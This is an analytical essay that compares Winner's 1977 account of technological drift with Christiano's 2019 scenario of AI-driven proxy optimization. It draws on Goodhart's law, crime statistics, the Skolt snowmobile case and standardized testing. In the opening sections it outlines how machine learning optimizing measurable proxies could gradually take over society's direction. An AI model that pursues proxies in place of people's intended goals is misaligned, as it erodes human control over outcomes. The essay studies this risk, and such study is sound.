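# Technological Drift and Proxy Optimization: Langdon Winner's 1977 Account and the 2019 "Going Out with a Whimper" Scenario

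## Two accounts of losing control without a takeover

Technological drift and proxy optimization are two explanations of how a society can lose control of its direction even if nobody seizes power, no machine has bad intentions, and every step looks reasonable. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, named technological drift in 1977. In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, described how proxy optimization could lead a society off course.

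In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) examined the belief that technology has slipped out of human control and follows its own course. He called the belief bizarre on its face but kept finding it in the writings of physicists, biologists, economists and novelists. He treated it as a clue to real problems, not as a doctrine to defend. In the version he labelled technological drift, control is lost without a runaway machine, because many technologies, each developed for narrow reasons, interact in more ways than any person or institution anticipates. Short of a disaster, hardly any means exist for regulating the results.

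Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* to replace what he considered a stereotype of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. Part I, the whimper scenario, describes a slower failure. Machine learning, in which computers improve at a task through data and trial and error, makes measurable goals much easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expected optimization of measurable goals to eventually replace human intentions in setting society's course. He added that none of the essay's concerns were new, and Winner's book is a natural place to look for an older version of them.

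### Unintended consequences before 1977

People have long worried that they lose control of their actions once they take them. Winner quotes a poem by Solon of Athens, which warns that all action carries danger and that nobody can tell at the start how a thing will end. He traces the idea through the Stoics and Machiavelli to the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that every action sets off a chain of reactions that the actor can neither foresee nor end. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat used the same idea to judge economists. In a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib, he says that a bad economist looks only at the visible effect of a policy, while a good one also considers the effects that take foresight.

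The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named five causes of unanticipated consequences in his 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Econlib describes the article as the first and most complete analysis of the subject. People act in ignorance, because they cannot know everything that affects the outcome. They make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider any other effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their basic values to act, whatever the consequences. And a public prediction can change people's behaviour so that it does not come true.

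Merton's list includes both people who could not have foreseen a consequence because they were ignorant and people who could have foreseen it but did not look because they were focused on an immediate interest. The phrase "unintended consequences" covers both cases, since it refers to any effects outside the stated aim, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. Better forecasting helps with ignorance, but it does much less for people whose immediate interests give them no reason to read the forecast.

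Merton analysed purposive action in general, while Robert Heilbroner, an economist at the New School for Social Research in New York, wrote about whole economies in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He started from Marx's line that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. The line expresses technological determinism, the thesis that a society's technology fixes its social order, and Heilbroner defended much of it. He thought productive technology advances along a roughly fixed sequence, because each stage depends on the knowledge and skills of the stage before. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble making a piston fit its cylinder when the metal-working trades were still young. He also thought each technology calls for a particular workforce and kind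 of supervision. Medieval craftsmen could work at home and at widely varying hours, but the steam-mill required less skilled workers who came to one site and kept to the machinery's timetable.

Heilbroner then partly retracted this view, acknowledging that societies influence where technology advances through the rewards they offer. The system of interchangeable parts failed to take root in France and England for lack of government interest or market demand, but it succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He settled for what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism", but he still had to explain why the idea that machines make history feels so convincing.

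Heilbroner explained determinism historically. Under market capitalism, firms adopt new machinery for market reasons, and the change reaches everyone else as an impersonal force. The laissez-faire ideology of the period also held back political control that might have cushioned the disruption. He therefore saw determinism as a problem of one epoch, that of "high capitalism and low socialism", in which technical change was unrestrained and the agencies able to guide it were "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. The article became a standard reference, and Smith (1994) reprinted it in *Does Technology Drive History?* as the classic that had renewed the debate.

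Ten years later, Winner quoted Heilbroner's sentence about the epoch but cut the words about capitalism and socialism. He suggested that "drift" was a better name for the condition than "determinism". Heilbroner had seen "one and only one grand avenue of advance", while Winner saw many currents of innovation moving toward uncertain destinations. Winner kept the idea that the agencies of control were weak. But his cut lost something useful, because Heilbroner had tied the problem to capitalism and to any socialism "based on maximizing production or minimizing costs". Output and cost are both numbers that managers can try to move, so Heilbroner's article already contained a kind of target.

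### Proxies, optimization pressure and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of a goal that is hard to measure. One of Christiano's examples is reported crime. City officials want less crime, but they cannot count crimes nobody reports, so they judge the police by the number of reported crimes.

Suppose that 1,000 crimes take place in a district each year and the police record 600 of them. As long as nobody's career depends on the figure, the recorded share will probably stay near 60 per cent, so a fall in recorded crimes to 480 is good evidence that crime itself has fallen to about 800. Now suppose the mayor promises promotion to any commander whose figure drops by a fifth. A commander can reach 480 by preventing 200 crimes, or by leaving crime at 1,000 and bringing the recorded share down to 48 per cent. Ways to lower the share include making complaints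 tedious to file, telling victims that the matter is too small, and entering thefts as lost property.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process searches for and selects options that score well on a given measure. In the police example, it depends on how many options the commanders try and how consistently they keep the ones that lower the number of reports. A commander who considers only adding a few patrols applies little pressure, and the number of reports will still carry information about crime. A department that tries fifty different procedures and keeps whatever lowers the number is likely to end up discouraging complaints, because adding tedious paperwork is easier than preventing crime. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, provided that the number of reports is the only thing anyone checks. Christiano's case for worrying about machine learning rests on optimization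 pressure, because people who use machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and search "massive spaces of possible actions".

Politicians have ordinary reasons to push for a lower reported crime rate. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (1974), an article on political pressure and crime reporting in Washington, D.C., notes that the root causes of crime may well be poverty, racism and inequality, but that attacking them directly is at best a long-term strategy. Short-run strategies rely on the police and the courts. An official who wants results before the next election will therefore turn to the police, who also keep the crime records.

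Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart coined the phrase at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had begun to adopt monetary targets in the early 1970s as a more manageable step towards controlling inflation. Each bank picked one measure of the money supply, usually the one that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could explain some of the trouble, but Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He concluded that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed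 upon it" by people who want to use it for control.

Goodhart meant the line as a joke. He said it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and that he had never expected anyone to use it seriously. The best-known version came from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

People subject to a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it, which explains the joke. This is the core of the Lucas critique, which holds that changing how a government controls an economy also changes how people in it behave. Merton's self-defeating prediction has a similar structure, because people react to a prediction about themselves and make it false. Goodhart added that authorities who set a target also want to show that they have met it. They may therefore hold back when they notice somebody manipulating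 the result, just as neither the mayor nor the commander wants to look for the missing reports.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same conclusion about social statistics around the same time. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. The published paper opens with the problem that had occupied Merton, that the projects modern societies plan to improve themselves do not always have their intended effects. The rule now known as Campbell's law holds that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the more they expose it to corruption and the more likely it is to distort the process they wanted to monitor.

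Goodhart's remark concerned the loss of a statistical relationship, while the second half of Campbell's law adds that the activity being measured suffers too. A police district that discourages complaints spoils a statistic and also polices worse, because victims stop coming forward and officers no longer hear what they need to know to prevent the next crime. Campbell did not conclude that governments should give up on numbers. He credited qualitative sociologists with the scepticism that crime and suicide rates deserve, and psychologists with the willingness to keep using measures they knew to be partly biased.

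Both laws describe tendencies without specifying how quickly a measure fails or how much pressure it can bear first. Societies have lived with distorted crime figures and missed monetary targets for decades without losing the ability to govern themselves, so Christiano's scenario depends on a large increase in that pressure as well as on bad proxies.

### Drift without an aim, and an aim at the wrong thing

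The same police force can also illustrate drift. Suppose the city buys patrol cars, then radios, then a central switchboard, so that officers reach callers sooner. Each purchase works as intended. Twenty years later, the officers no longer walk the streets, residents do not know them by name, and witnesses have stopped talking to them. Nobody chose this outcome or earned a promotion by causing it. In contrast, the commander who got the reports down by discouraging victims improved the score by harming the public.

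Drift requires no aim beyond the narrow purpose of each purchase, whereas proxy optimization requires a person, an institution or a trained AI system to pursue the wrong target hard. Drift will produce side effects of many kinds, some of them welcome, and a city that notices a bad one has to overcome habit and expense to correct it. Proxy optimization will concentrate the damage in whatever the measure leaves out. A correction that leaves the measure and the rewards in place will also meet resistance, because the same search that found the first loophole can find another.

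The contrast may be less clear in practice. The patrol cars also served a measurable goal, answering calls faster, and Heilbroner's societies were trying to raise output or cut costs. If most of the narrow reasons behind drift turn out to be scores that people were trying to improve, then Winner was already describing a weak form of proxy optimization in 1977, and AI strengthens an existing pressure. If not, machine learning adds a pressure that drift lacked.

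## Winner's account of technological drift, 1977

Winner arrived at the idea of drift by questioning how far society chooses its technology. He thought critics of technological determinism were too comfortable in replying that a new device only creates an option, which nobody has to take. His example was the supertanker. Aristotle Onassis, the Greek shipping magnate, did decide to build a fleet of supertankers, and the designers chose the shape of the ships and the organisation of work on board. But when a badly built tanker breaks up and covers a beach in oil, decades of technical and social change have also contributed to the accident. Winner doubts that society chose all of those changes, writing on page 86 that "we do not remember having been consulted".

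Winner took the point from Karl Marx, who wrote that the division of labour in early manufacturing took shape "behind the backs of actors". Marx knew that inventors and owners make decisions, but he doubted that anyone gets to decide the overall pattern, because it builds up through many small adjustments to whatever machinery is at hand. Winner kept this idea but gave up on the laws of history that Friedrich Engels and other Marxists had hoped to find. Without such laws the process has no fixed destination, so he prefers the word "drift" (p. 88).

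### From narrow purposes to unwelcome results

Winner uses computing to illustrate the narrow purposes at the start of drift. The engineers who increase the machines' capacity seldom take an interest in the full range of uses, and the people who run a particular application know very little about its effects on society. Nobody has to be careless for this to happen, because each person knows what their own job requires and no job covers the whole system.

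The technologies then affect one another. Foresight falls behind as their number grows, because ten technologies form 45 pairs that might interact, and twenty form 190. Studying all twenty separately doesn't show how any two of them interact, let alone larger combinations. Winner makes a similar point when he says that thinking only about a tool and its use is like noticing that B follows A while forgetting the other twenty-four letters and all the words they can form.

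Institutions seldom regulate the combined result of many people using their own devices unless the danger is extreme, as with the precautions against accidental nuclear war that Winner later recalls. Otherwise people control only their own devices, just as motorists control their cars but not the congestion they create together.

According to pluralism, a theory in American political science, the people harmed by the result would organise and fight back. Winner traces the theory from James Madison to the twentieth-century political scientists David Truman and Robert Dahl. In a pluralist democracy, people notice what is good or bad for them, form groups around it, and bargain with other groups over scarce resources. The system protects people because somebody looks after each interest.

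Drift undermines the theory at its starting point, because people cannot organise around an interest they do not yet know they have. Residents did not form groups against air pollution before the air was dirty, and few people worried about their privacy before the information systems that eroded it had spread. Winner jokes on page 90 that democratic politics, which already had the pork barrel (public money for a politician's home district) and log rolling (the trading of votes), might now acquire "barndoor closure", the habit of acting after the damage is done. Technological change thus gives the political system "a new class of 'losers'". Groups that form this late can ask for compensation or a fairer share of the benefits, but they can no longer take part in the decision that caused the harm.

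The people who gain from a new machine usually know it from the first day, because they bought it for a purpose, while the people who lose may need years to find out. Bargaining among existing groups will therefore favour the adopters even if every official is honest and every group gets a fair hearing. This is a more serious problem for pluralism than the familiar complaint that rich groups have more influence than poor ones, because campaign finance rules and better legal aid would not fix it.

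How much damage this does depends on how fast the effects arrive and whether anyone can undo them. A noisy city can become quieter again, so a late campaign for quiet may still succeed. Winner claims only that the changes are often very fast and in some cases irreversible. Other political scientists hoped that better research would help the losers organise sooner, but Winner did not think it would be enough.

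### The Skolts and the snowmobile

Winner's main example comes from *The Snowmobile Revolution*, a 1973 study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto of the Skolts, a Sámi people (Winner and Pelto use the older name, Lapps) who lived largely by herding reindeer. After the Second World War, Finland had to cede Petsamo to the Soviet Union, and about four hundred Skolts lost their homes. *The Skolt Lapps Today* (1976) recounts that they resettled in two areas of Finland's northeastern borderlands, the larger at Sevettijärvi.

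The snowmobile arrived in the region in the early 1960s. Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971), in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions*, followed its spread from Utsjoki, the parish to the north, where four young, wealthy herders with influence in their herding association bought snowmobiles in late 1962. Until then, herders in their district had used reindeer sleds and skis. They often stayed in the backlands with the animals for weeks and could hold only one or two main roundups in a season. With snowmobiles, eight to ten drivers could search some 2,000 square kilometres for scattered groups of reindeer and sleep at home. In the 1968–69 season, herders there used about 40 snowmobiles to gather 5,110 reindeer for six main roundups.

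Winner writes that a schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to Sevettijärvi for fishing trips, and that the Skolts soon began using snowmobiles for herding. They wanted to herd faster and with less effort, and they did, but they did not choose the other changes that followed.

Because snowmobiles could collect the animals quickly, the herders gave up the winter practices that had kept them close to their reindeer. Tame reindeer went wild, and then only an organised group of snowmobiles could catch them. Herders now needed the snowmobiles, because a family that went back to skis would have been chasing wild animals. The herds also shrank as fertility fell, possibly because the mechanised roundups put pregnant females under physical strain.

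A snowmobile cost about $1,000 to $1,400 in 1969, not including fuel and repairs. According to Müller-Wille and Pelto, the early buyers had gained such an advantage that herders who had waited had to take on a severe financial burden or leave herding. Many Skolt families sold their stock to pay the bills and eventually gave up herding.

The winners were the families who could master the machines and get along in a money economy. They also had better access to the washing machines, telephones and chain saws that people were coming to see as necessities. The losers included people with the most traditional knowledge. Some became unemployed, which was new in Skolt culture, and others swallowed their pride and worked for wages. Winner concludes that a highly egalitarian society became hierarchical "almost overnight".

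The case shows the difference between choosing a technology and adapting to it. The first buyers had a real choice, since the old way of herding still worked for them and they could afford to experiment. A few years later, other people's decisions had left poorer families to choose between debt and giving up their livelihood. Each purchase was legally voluntary, but it would be odd to say that the community chose to have rich and poor. Competition was enough to push all the herders in the same direction, without anyone setting them a target or rewarding them for reaching a number.

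Winner simplified the story in a few places. He says the snowmobile replaced dogsleds, whereas Müller-Wille and Pelto describe reindeer sleds. He also says it let the Skolts do the annual roundup in a single operation, which fits poorly with the six roundups in Utsjoki. His "blitz" of machines suits the open fells of Utsjoki better than the forests farther south, where the Skolts found it more practical to combine snowmobiles with dogs and men on skis.

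Cause and effect are also less certain than Winner's version suggests. The explanation for the falling fertility was a conjecture, and bad weather can shrink herds too. Several hundred reindeer starved in the Utsjoki district in the spring of 1968. Müller-Wille and Pelto were also more cautious about inequality, writing that there "may be" a growing gap between those who owned the machines and those who did not. They add that, around the same time, better roads, refrigerator trucks and mobile slaughterhouses had opened up distant markets, and reindeer meat had become a delicacy in southern cities. A faster roundup is worth much more to a herder who can sell the extra meat. Winner attributes nearly all the change to one machine, but drift requires several technologies to interact, so these details make the case a better example of it.

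Snowmobiles did not have the same effect everywhere. Nakada (2021) surveyed four cases of herding in the forests of Sakha in Russia and found that snowmobiles did not necessarily bring a change as drastic as that of the Skolts. In *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?* (2009), Stammler argued that the snowmobile was less revolutionary on the Russian tundra, although he noted that "snowmobile revolution" had become a standard phrase for rapid change in the Arctic. This variation counts against strict determinism, because these places should look more alike if the machine by itself fixed the social order. The variation is compatible with drift, where the outcome depends on what else is present when the machine arrives. But an account that fits such different outcomes cannot predict which of them a given community will get.

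Pelto rejected both the view that technology and economics determine everything and the view that culture does. He found equally strong evidence that the snowmobile had changed work and households and that individual differences affected how people coped.

### Effects that people could have foreseen

Winner sorted unintended consequences by how they come about. Some are purely physical, as when a factory dumps mercury into a brook and harms the wildlife downstream, or when several chemicals build up over many years with effects that are much harder to trace. In both cases one physical event causes another, and a biologist can study the process without asking what anybody wanted.

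Other effects come about through people's desires and decisions. Commentators say the car changed the American family, but it did so because families decided to drive, move and live differently. Winner thinks the language of cause and effect is not enough to explain such changes, and that an explanation must also include intention, use and moral responsibility. Nobody knows at first what people will do with a new device. Pascal, Leibniz and Babbage had no idea how people would later use their calculating machines, and Philo Farnsworth had only a very limited sense of what his television tube would mean for society.

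The distinction matters for prediction. A laboratory can test a pesticide on fish before a company sells it, but no comparable test would have shown how Skolt families would respond to their neighbours' snowmobiles, because the response depended on prices, skills, pride and how many neighbours had already bought one.

Winner also separates effects that nobody could have foreseen from those that people could have foreseen and limited but did not. He accepts that some effects will always be unforeseeable, and quotes Nietzsche, who thought that people might see the consequences of an action five steps ahead at most. But he refuses to put every modern complaint in this category. Cities needed no new science to know that more engines would make more noise, and they could have limited the noise before it endangered health. Winner argues that people could often have foreseen and avoided pollution,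 congestion and unemployment too, but ended up "both surprised and impotent".

Better forecasts would do little about harm that people could already foresee. Merton had attributed people's neglect of foreseeable harm to their immediate interests, and Winner extended the idea from individuals to a whole culture.

### "Not not intended" and voluntary determinism

Winner writes on page 97 that unintended consequences are "not not intended", a deliberate double negative meaning that the original plan seldom contains anything aimed at preventing them. For example, engineers who widen a road do not intend to fill a neighbourhood with noise, but they also make no plans to keep it quiet. A reader can check such a claim by looking for safeguards in the plan.

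Winner also argues that people in Western societies have known for two hundred years that technologies do more than their makers intend, and have come to count on it. When they support an innovation, they hope for unplanned benefits and accept that there will be unplanned harms too. In his terms, every intention contains a concealed "unintention". He asks the reader to imagine a world in which each technology did exactly what its makers intended. That world would be much smaller, and few people would want to live in it. He says this is why people now laugh at the utopians who wanted to know the outcomes in advance.

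Winner calls the result "voluntary determinism" because accumulated side effects carry society along and people agree to this in the name of progress, as long as nobody insists too soon on knowing where it is going. In one of his examples, children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists began studying its effects on them.

As evidence of this commitment, Winner cites people's strong reactions to any talk of limits. A National Academy of Sciences report on assessing technology repeatedly disclaimed any wish to curb or restrain it. The novelist Ayn Rand called a restricted technology "a contradiction in terms". These quotations show that restraint was unpopular in some influential circles, but not how firms and agencies made their decisions. An official who overlooked noise because of a deadline may have had no concealed wish.

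The word "voluntary" poses another difficulty. Winner writes that "we" are committed to following the drift, but a few pages earlier he observed that relatively few people make choices that bind everyone else, and that nobody had consulted the public about supertankers. The Skolt families who lost their herds had not agreed to a gamble on progress either. Some people accept the drift because they expect to gain from it, and others go along because they have no alternative. If the first group is small and powerful, voluntary determinism describes its outlook fairly well but describes the whole society poorly.

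### What Winner accepted and what he rejected

Winner introduces the drift mechanism as a story told in "a widely diverse collection of contemporary writings", not as his own discovery, and later calls it a litany. He accepts much of it, agreeing that outcomes are uncertain, that nobody chose many of the most important ones, and that the institutions that might limit them are weak. But he rejects the suggestion that all this is new.

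Winner's main objection is to how writers on technology think about choice and control. He complains on page 91 that they switch between analysing technology's impact, as if people were billiard balls, and announcing that humanity is free to shape its future. He takes this as a sign of "something defective" in their thinking. The Skolts chose the snowmobile, so it is wrong to treat them as passive objects of its impact, but they did not choose the new inequality, so it is equally wrong to say that they were shaping their future. Similarly, a skilled herder could control a snowmobile perfectly and still have no control over what it cost to remain a herder.

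Drift also excludes what a technology needs in order to work, which Winner discusses next as the technological imperative. A car needs fuel, repair shops and highways, and a society that depends on electricity has to build enough power stations to supply it. People often have to meet these requirements before any side effects appear. The Skolts' need for cash is one such requirement, because a snowmobile is useless to a herder who can't buy fuel or spare parts.

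By page 226, where Winner sets out his own theory of technological politics, side effects play almost no part in his argument. The theory holds that large technical systems shape the choices and institutions that are supposed to govern them, and he says it gives "little weight" to remote and unintended side effects. He suspects that complaints about side effects mostly serve to justify another layer of technology. He also thinks these complaints direct attention to the wrong machines. Social scientists of the 1970s were focused on supersonic aircraft, cable television and satellites, while the systems people had lived with for decades seemed too familiar to question. Winner wanted to examine the whole structure, which he considered "badly made" even when people used it exactly as intended.

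Drift is only part of Winner's view. It explains how people with fairly stable goals end up with results they did not want. Winner came to think that large systems also change the goals, a process he called reverse adaptation, which a theory of side effects does little to explain.

### Complexity, and the case for muddling through

Winner returns to drift near the end of the book, in a chapter on complexity, where he argues that ignorance is growing along with knowledge. He measures ignorance by how much of the available knowledge a person or organisation does not understand. By some estimates at the time, scientific knowledge was doubling every ten years. At that rate, someone who learns as much as a predecessor did thirty years earlier understands only an eighth as large a share of the available knowledge.

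In Winner's account, everyone becomes a specialist who takes most of the world on trust. He calls this condition manifest social complexity, meaning that society has so many specialised and connected parts that nobody understands how they all fit together. Electronics adds concealed complexity. Clerks used to handle bank transfers and travel bookings, and someone knew what was going on at every step. Computers now do this work, which is easier for customers but hides the connections.

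Winner thinks it matters that people don't understand the systems they use, because access to a system gives them no influence over its design or over what it produces. Many people would disagree, since nobody needs to understand plumbing to turn on a tap, and Winner grants that this kind of ignorance saves a lot of time. He also did not expect new intellectual tools to restore an understanding of the whole. He had surveyed the candidates, including systems analysis and artificial intelligence, and found that they were good at particular tasks but gave no clearer view of the whole. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had hoped that a general theory of systems would reunite the sciences, but he lived to see it become one more academic specialty.

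Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, thought that a society could manage well without anyone understanding the whole. In his 1959 essay "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", he attacked the idea that officials should list all their goals, study every option and choose the best. He wrote that this method "assumes intellectual capacities and sources of information that men simply do not possess". He recommended disjointed incrementalism, in which officials consider only policies they expect to change the present situation slightly. They need to understand only the next step and can leave the rest to others.

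Lindblom argued that many small, partial decisions should add up to something sensible because a value that one agency neglects will often be another's main concern. Each important interest has a "watchdog", and the watchdogs bargain until they reach a settlement they can live with. Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment. Wikisum's *The intelligence of democracy*, a summary of his 1965 book, gives the example of pedestrians who pass each other on the right without anyone directing them. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he went beyond the usual argument that dividing power prevents its abuse, claiming that decisions involving many independent groups are also more rational and balanced than those made by a central authority.

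*Incrementalism* (2015) separates two theories in this work, a critique of comprehensive planning and an argument for small steps as the alternative, and judges that the critique has held up well. Winner agrees with the critique, since he too believes that nobody can take in the whole, but he objects to the optimism about small steps. Lindblom's scheme reminds him of Adam Smith's invisible hand, which leads people who pursue their own gain to benefit society without meaning to. Winner asks what guarantees the benefit. He suggests that if things become complex enough, or change fast enough, a second, malevolent hand might have the firmer grip. Each new technology may solve one problem and still add to what he calls "helpless drift" (p. 294).

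Winner's evidence is the modern city, where one improvement after another has produced as many troubles as benefits. This evidence is inconclusive because he uses the American city to support two different claims. On page 96 he uses it to show that "one rational plan" after another had unwanted results, and on page 293 to show the failure of adjustment without a plan. A defender of Lindblom could accept the description and reply that the grand plans did the damage, and that small steps at least leave people a chance to notice a mistake and turn back. Lindblom also never promised a good result in every case, since he had conceded that some interests may lack a strong enough watchdog.

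Speed is a bigger problem for Lindblom. He wrote that certain kinds of change are tolerable "only if they occur slowly", and he relied on small decisions to keep change slow. In Utsjoki every decision was small. Herders bought snowmobiles one at a time, and no public agency had to approve a sharp change in policy. Yet the reindeer sled disappeared within four years. During that time, the families who would have to leave herding had no watchdog, because at the start they did not know they would be the ones to leave.

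## Winner on how means and measurements reshape ends

Lindblom's watchdogs can guard an interest only while the people who hold it keep wanting roughly the same thing, and Winner doubted that they do. The Skolts could at least judge the snowmobile by what they had wanted at the start. Under reverse adaptation, which Winner defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means" (p. 229), people lose that standard because their wants change.

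Others had noticed this before Winner. The audio journal Mars Hill Audio introduces an excerpt from the book with Robert Merton's remark that technique "turns means into ends", so that know-how comes to seem valuable for its own sake. Winner's main source was the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who had argued that modern societies choose techniques for their efficiency and hardly discuss what the techniques are for. Winner tried to develop these complaints into an explanation of how means become ends.

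### The ordinary picture of tools

Winner breaks down the way most people think of using tools into four steps. The same person starts with an end in mind, chooses an instrument from a few alternatives, uses it properly, and judges the result by the original end. A farmer who wants to get his grain across a river might compare a ferry with a bridge, build the bridge, and see whether the grain arrives.

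Winner thinks this sequence is "the exception rather than the rule" in a society of large, connected systems, because hardly anybody takes part in all of it. Consumers come in at the last step. They enjoy electricity, for example, but had no say in the goals or design of the grid, and Winner prefers to call what they do "utilization" rather than "use." Employees come in at the middle step, where the parts have to work together, and he finds the important cases of reverse adaptation there.

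Winner acknowledges that people want things, think and make decisions at every step, and that nobody he cites believes the car literally drives itself. He also accepts the economist Jacob Schmookler's finding that markets influenced which inventions people made over many decades, but says markets may not be decisive.

### How general ends become particular ones

The reversal begins when the means get very good. According to Ellul, people then treat the ends as already known and concentrate on finding better techniques. They still talk about happiness or justice, but the words no longer affect what anyone does.

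General ends then become attached to particular instruments. In Winner's examples, the desire to move about becomes the desire for a car, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Because of the technological imperative, a person who wants one of these also has to support the whole chain of things it depends on. Winner says that whenever he switches on his electric typewriter, he votes for everything connected to Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company.

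When people define an end in terms of a particular means, they consider fewer solutions. If a town's residents want to reach the shops easily, the town could widen the road or let shops open nearer the houses. If they want to drive to the shops easily, the town will widen the road. Still, a wish has to become specific before anyone can act on it, and a person who wants a telephone in order to talk to a distant sister has not lost sight of the original end. Redefining the end does harm only when the means serves the original end badly and people have stopped checking whether it serves that end well.

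Standards that belong to machinery also spread to the rest of life. Efficiency, the most output for each unit of input, is important on an assembly line. Winner claims that people now apply it to leisure, learning and conversation, and that they admire speed just as indiscriminately. His example is the fashion for speed-reading courses, associated with the American teacher Evelyn Wood, which aimed at more words per minute and better comprehension. Nietzsche had advised readers to take a walk and think over what they found in books, which would be lost time by the standards of these courses.

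Winner reports two explanations for the spread. The first is psychological and comes from Kenneth Keniston, a psychologist who studied alienated young people. He believed that American society demanded so much problem-solving and self-control that these habits came to dominate the whole personality, at the expense of play and fantasy. The second explanation concerns the situations in which people make decisions. If a library committee listens only to arguments about cost per visitor, a librarian who loves the quiet reading room for its own sake will have to defend it by counting visitors, even if her values have not changed.

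Winner gives little evidence for the psychological explanation. He says he is "hard pressed" to see how people could keep the standards of work out of the rest of their lives in the long run, though he grants that heroic efforts might succeed. Plenty of people are meticulous at work and careless at home, and he offers no survey or comparison showing that they are becoming rarer. The explanation from decision-making assumes less, only that a committee has a rule about which reasons count.

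### Measurement and the college entrance tests

People who run a technique want to know how well it is working, so they develop further techniques to measure it. On page 234, Winner observes that a method of measurement recognises certain factors "while blocking out all others". The people and institutions being measured adapt to the method, because a school or student that does not fit the form cannot get a proper evaluation.

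Winner's example is the computer-scored entrance test for American colleges. The test could register only what a student could show by filling in squares with a pencil in four hours. Students and teachers soon learned what counted, and it was not unusual for high-school seniors to spend most of their time practising likely kinds of question. The multiple-choice tests did not measure writing. An official of the testing organisation said that, according to teachers, if the College Board did not require writing in its basic programme, "writing won't be valued in the schools". Winner concludes that techniques of measurement become "purely self-fulfilling".

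This could happen even in a school full of teachers who love essays. Suppose an English teacher spends two of his five weekly hours with a class on writing. Moving one of those hours to vocabulary drills would raise the class's scores a little, and no score would reflect the loss in writing. If a teacher at a nearby school makes the change, her students gain an advantage in applying to college. The first teacher must then choose between his view of education and his students' prospects, which puts him in much the same position as a herder whose neighbours had bought snowmobiles.

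The test makers knew what they were leaving out. In *Organic Necessity*, an essay on a book about the philosophy of technology, Baird (2000) describes how Henry Chauncey, the first president of the Educational Testing Service, worked in the late 1940s with the Harvard psychologist Henry Murray on a test that would give a fuller picture of a person. People would have had to grade it by hand. In January 1950 Chauncey gave up on the project, calling Murray's methods "laborious and subjective". He explained that he wanted to measure some important factors that would be "useful on an actuarial basis" in predicting success, and that he did not need a complete understanding of each individual.

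That aim was modest, and a narrow test might serve it well. An insurer can predict accidents from a driver's age without assuming that age and skill are the same thing. Problems start when schools teach to the test, which is the situation Goodhart and Campbell described.

Chauncey's decision also complicates Winner's picture, in which efficiency overrides every other value. Baird says that people who call a test objective have accuracy, fairness and cost in mind, and that Chauncey accepted somewhat less accuracy in return for the lower cost and fairness of machine grading. Machine grading rules out favouritism among applicants, which is a moral end, so the narrow measure was adopted partly because people cared about something other than output.

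Winner's evidence that schools stopped valuing writing is weaker than his conclusion suggests. The official was passing on a warning from teachers about what would happen, and Winner mentions only "genuine concern" that writing skills were deteriorating. He gives no figures for how much writing schools assigned before and after the tests became important. If students' writing did get worse, the tests may have been only one cause.

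It is also unclear whether the teachers' ends changed or only their behaviour. A teacher who drills vocabulary but regrets it has responded to an incentive without changing his idea of a good education. Full reverse adaptation happens when he, or the younger colleague who replaces him, comes to think that a good command of English is whatever the test measures. One way to tell would be to stop using the test for a few years. The reluctant teacher would go back to essays, while the converted one would keep drilling or ask for another test. Winner's example doesn't settle the question because the tests were still in use.

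### Why large systems try to control their own purposes

In the next chapter, Winner moves from people to what he calls megatechnical systems, such as a national electricity supply or an aerospace programme. These consist of many machines, employees and organisations that depend on one another, so a failure in one part can stop the rest.

Suppose a company spends ten years building a power station. It needs fuel, building permits, lenders, and customers who will still want the electricity when the station opens. The managers cannot leave any of this to chance, so they plan, which in Winner's sense means bringing whatever they depend on under their control. They may buy a coal mine to secure their fuel. But they also depend on what the public wants, and if people decide in the ninth year to use less electricity, that will do as much damage as a strike at the mine. It therefore makes sense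 for the managers to try to control demand as well.

This leads Winner to his basic hypothesis that, beyond a certain level of technological development, freely chosen, strongly asserted purposes become "a luxury that can no longer be permitted" (p. 238). Managers who adjust the public's ends to suit their equipment are highly rational if rationality means getting all the parts to work smoothly together, but if it means fitting means to ends, they are doing the reverse.

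Winner describes five patterns this can follow. The first is control of markets, where he relies on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, whose examples include General Motors and U.S. Steel. A large firm can buy its supplier, so the two no longer bargain over price. It can also use its size to dictate terms to smaller firms, or sign contracts that fix prices and quantities years ahead. Each method makes the firm less exposed to buyers and sellers changing their minds.

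Firms and agencies also influence the political bodies that are supposed to regulate them, and Christiano later expected the same of corporations. Winner mentions Standard Oil, which spent millions fighting laws against pollution. He says the best examples are public agencies that can write their own instructions, such as the Army Corps of Engineers.

An organisation that has achieved its purpose may look for a new mission. After NASA had put men on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of aircraft, expeditions to the planets and colonies on asteroids. On the ordinary view of tools, the country might instead have retired the agency or given it some other job. Winner thought all the agency's proposals rested on the same argument, that the country should not break up such a fine team. He paraphrased it as "Give the system something to do. Anything."

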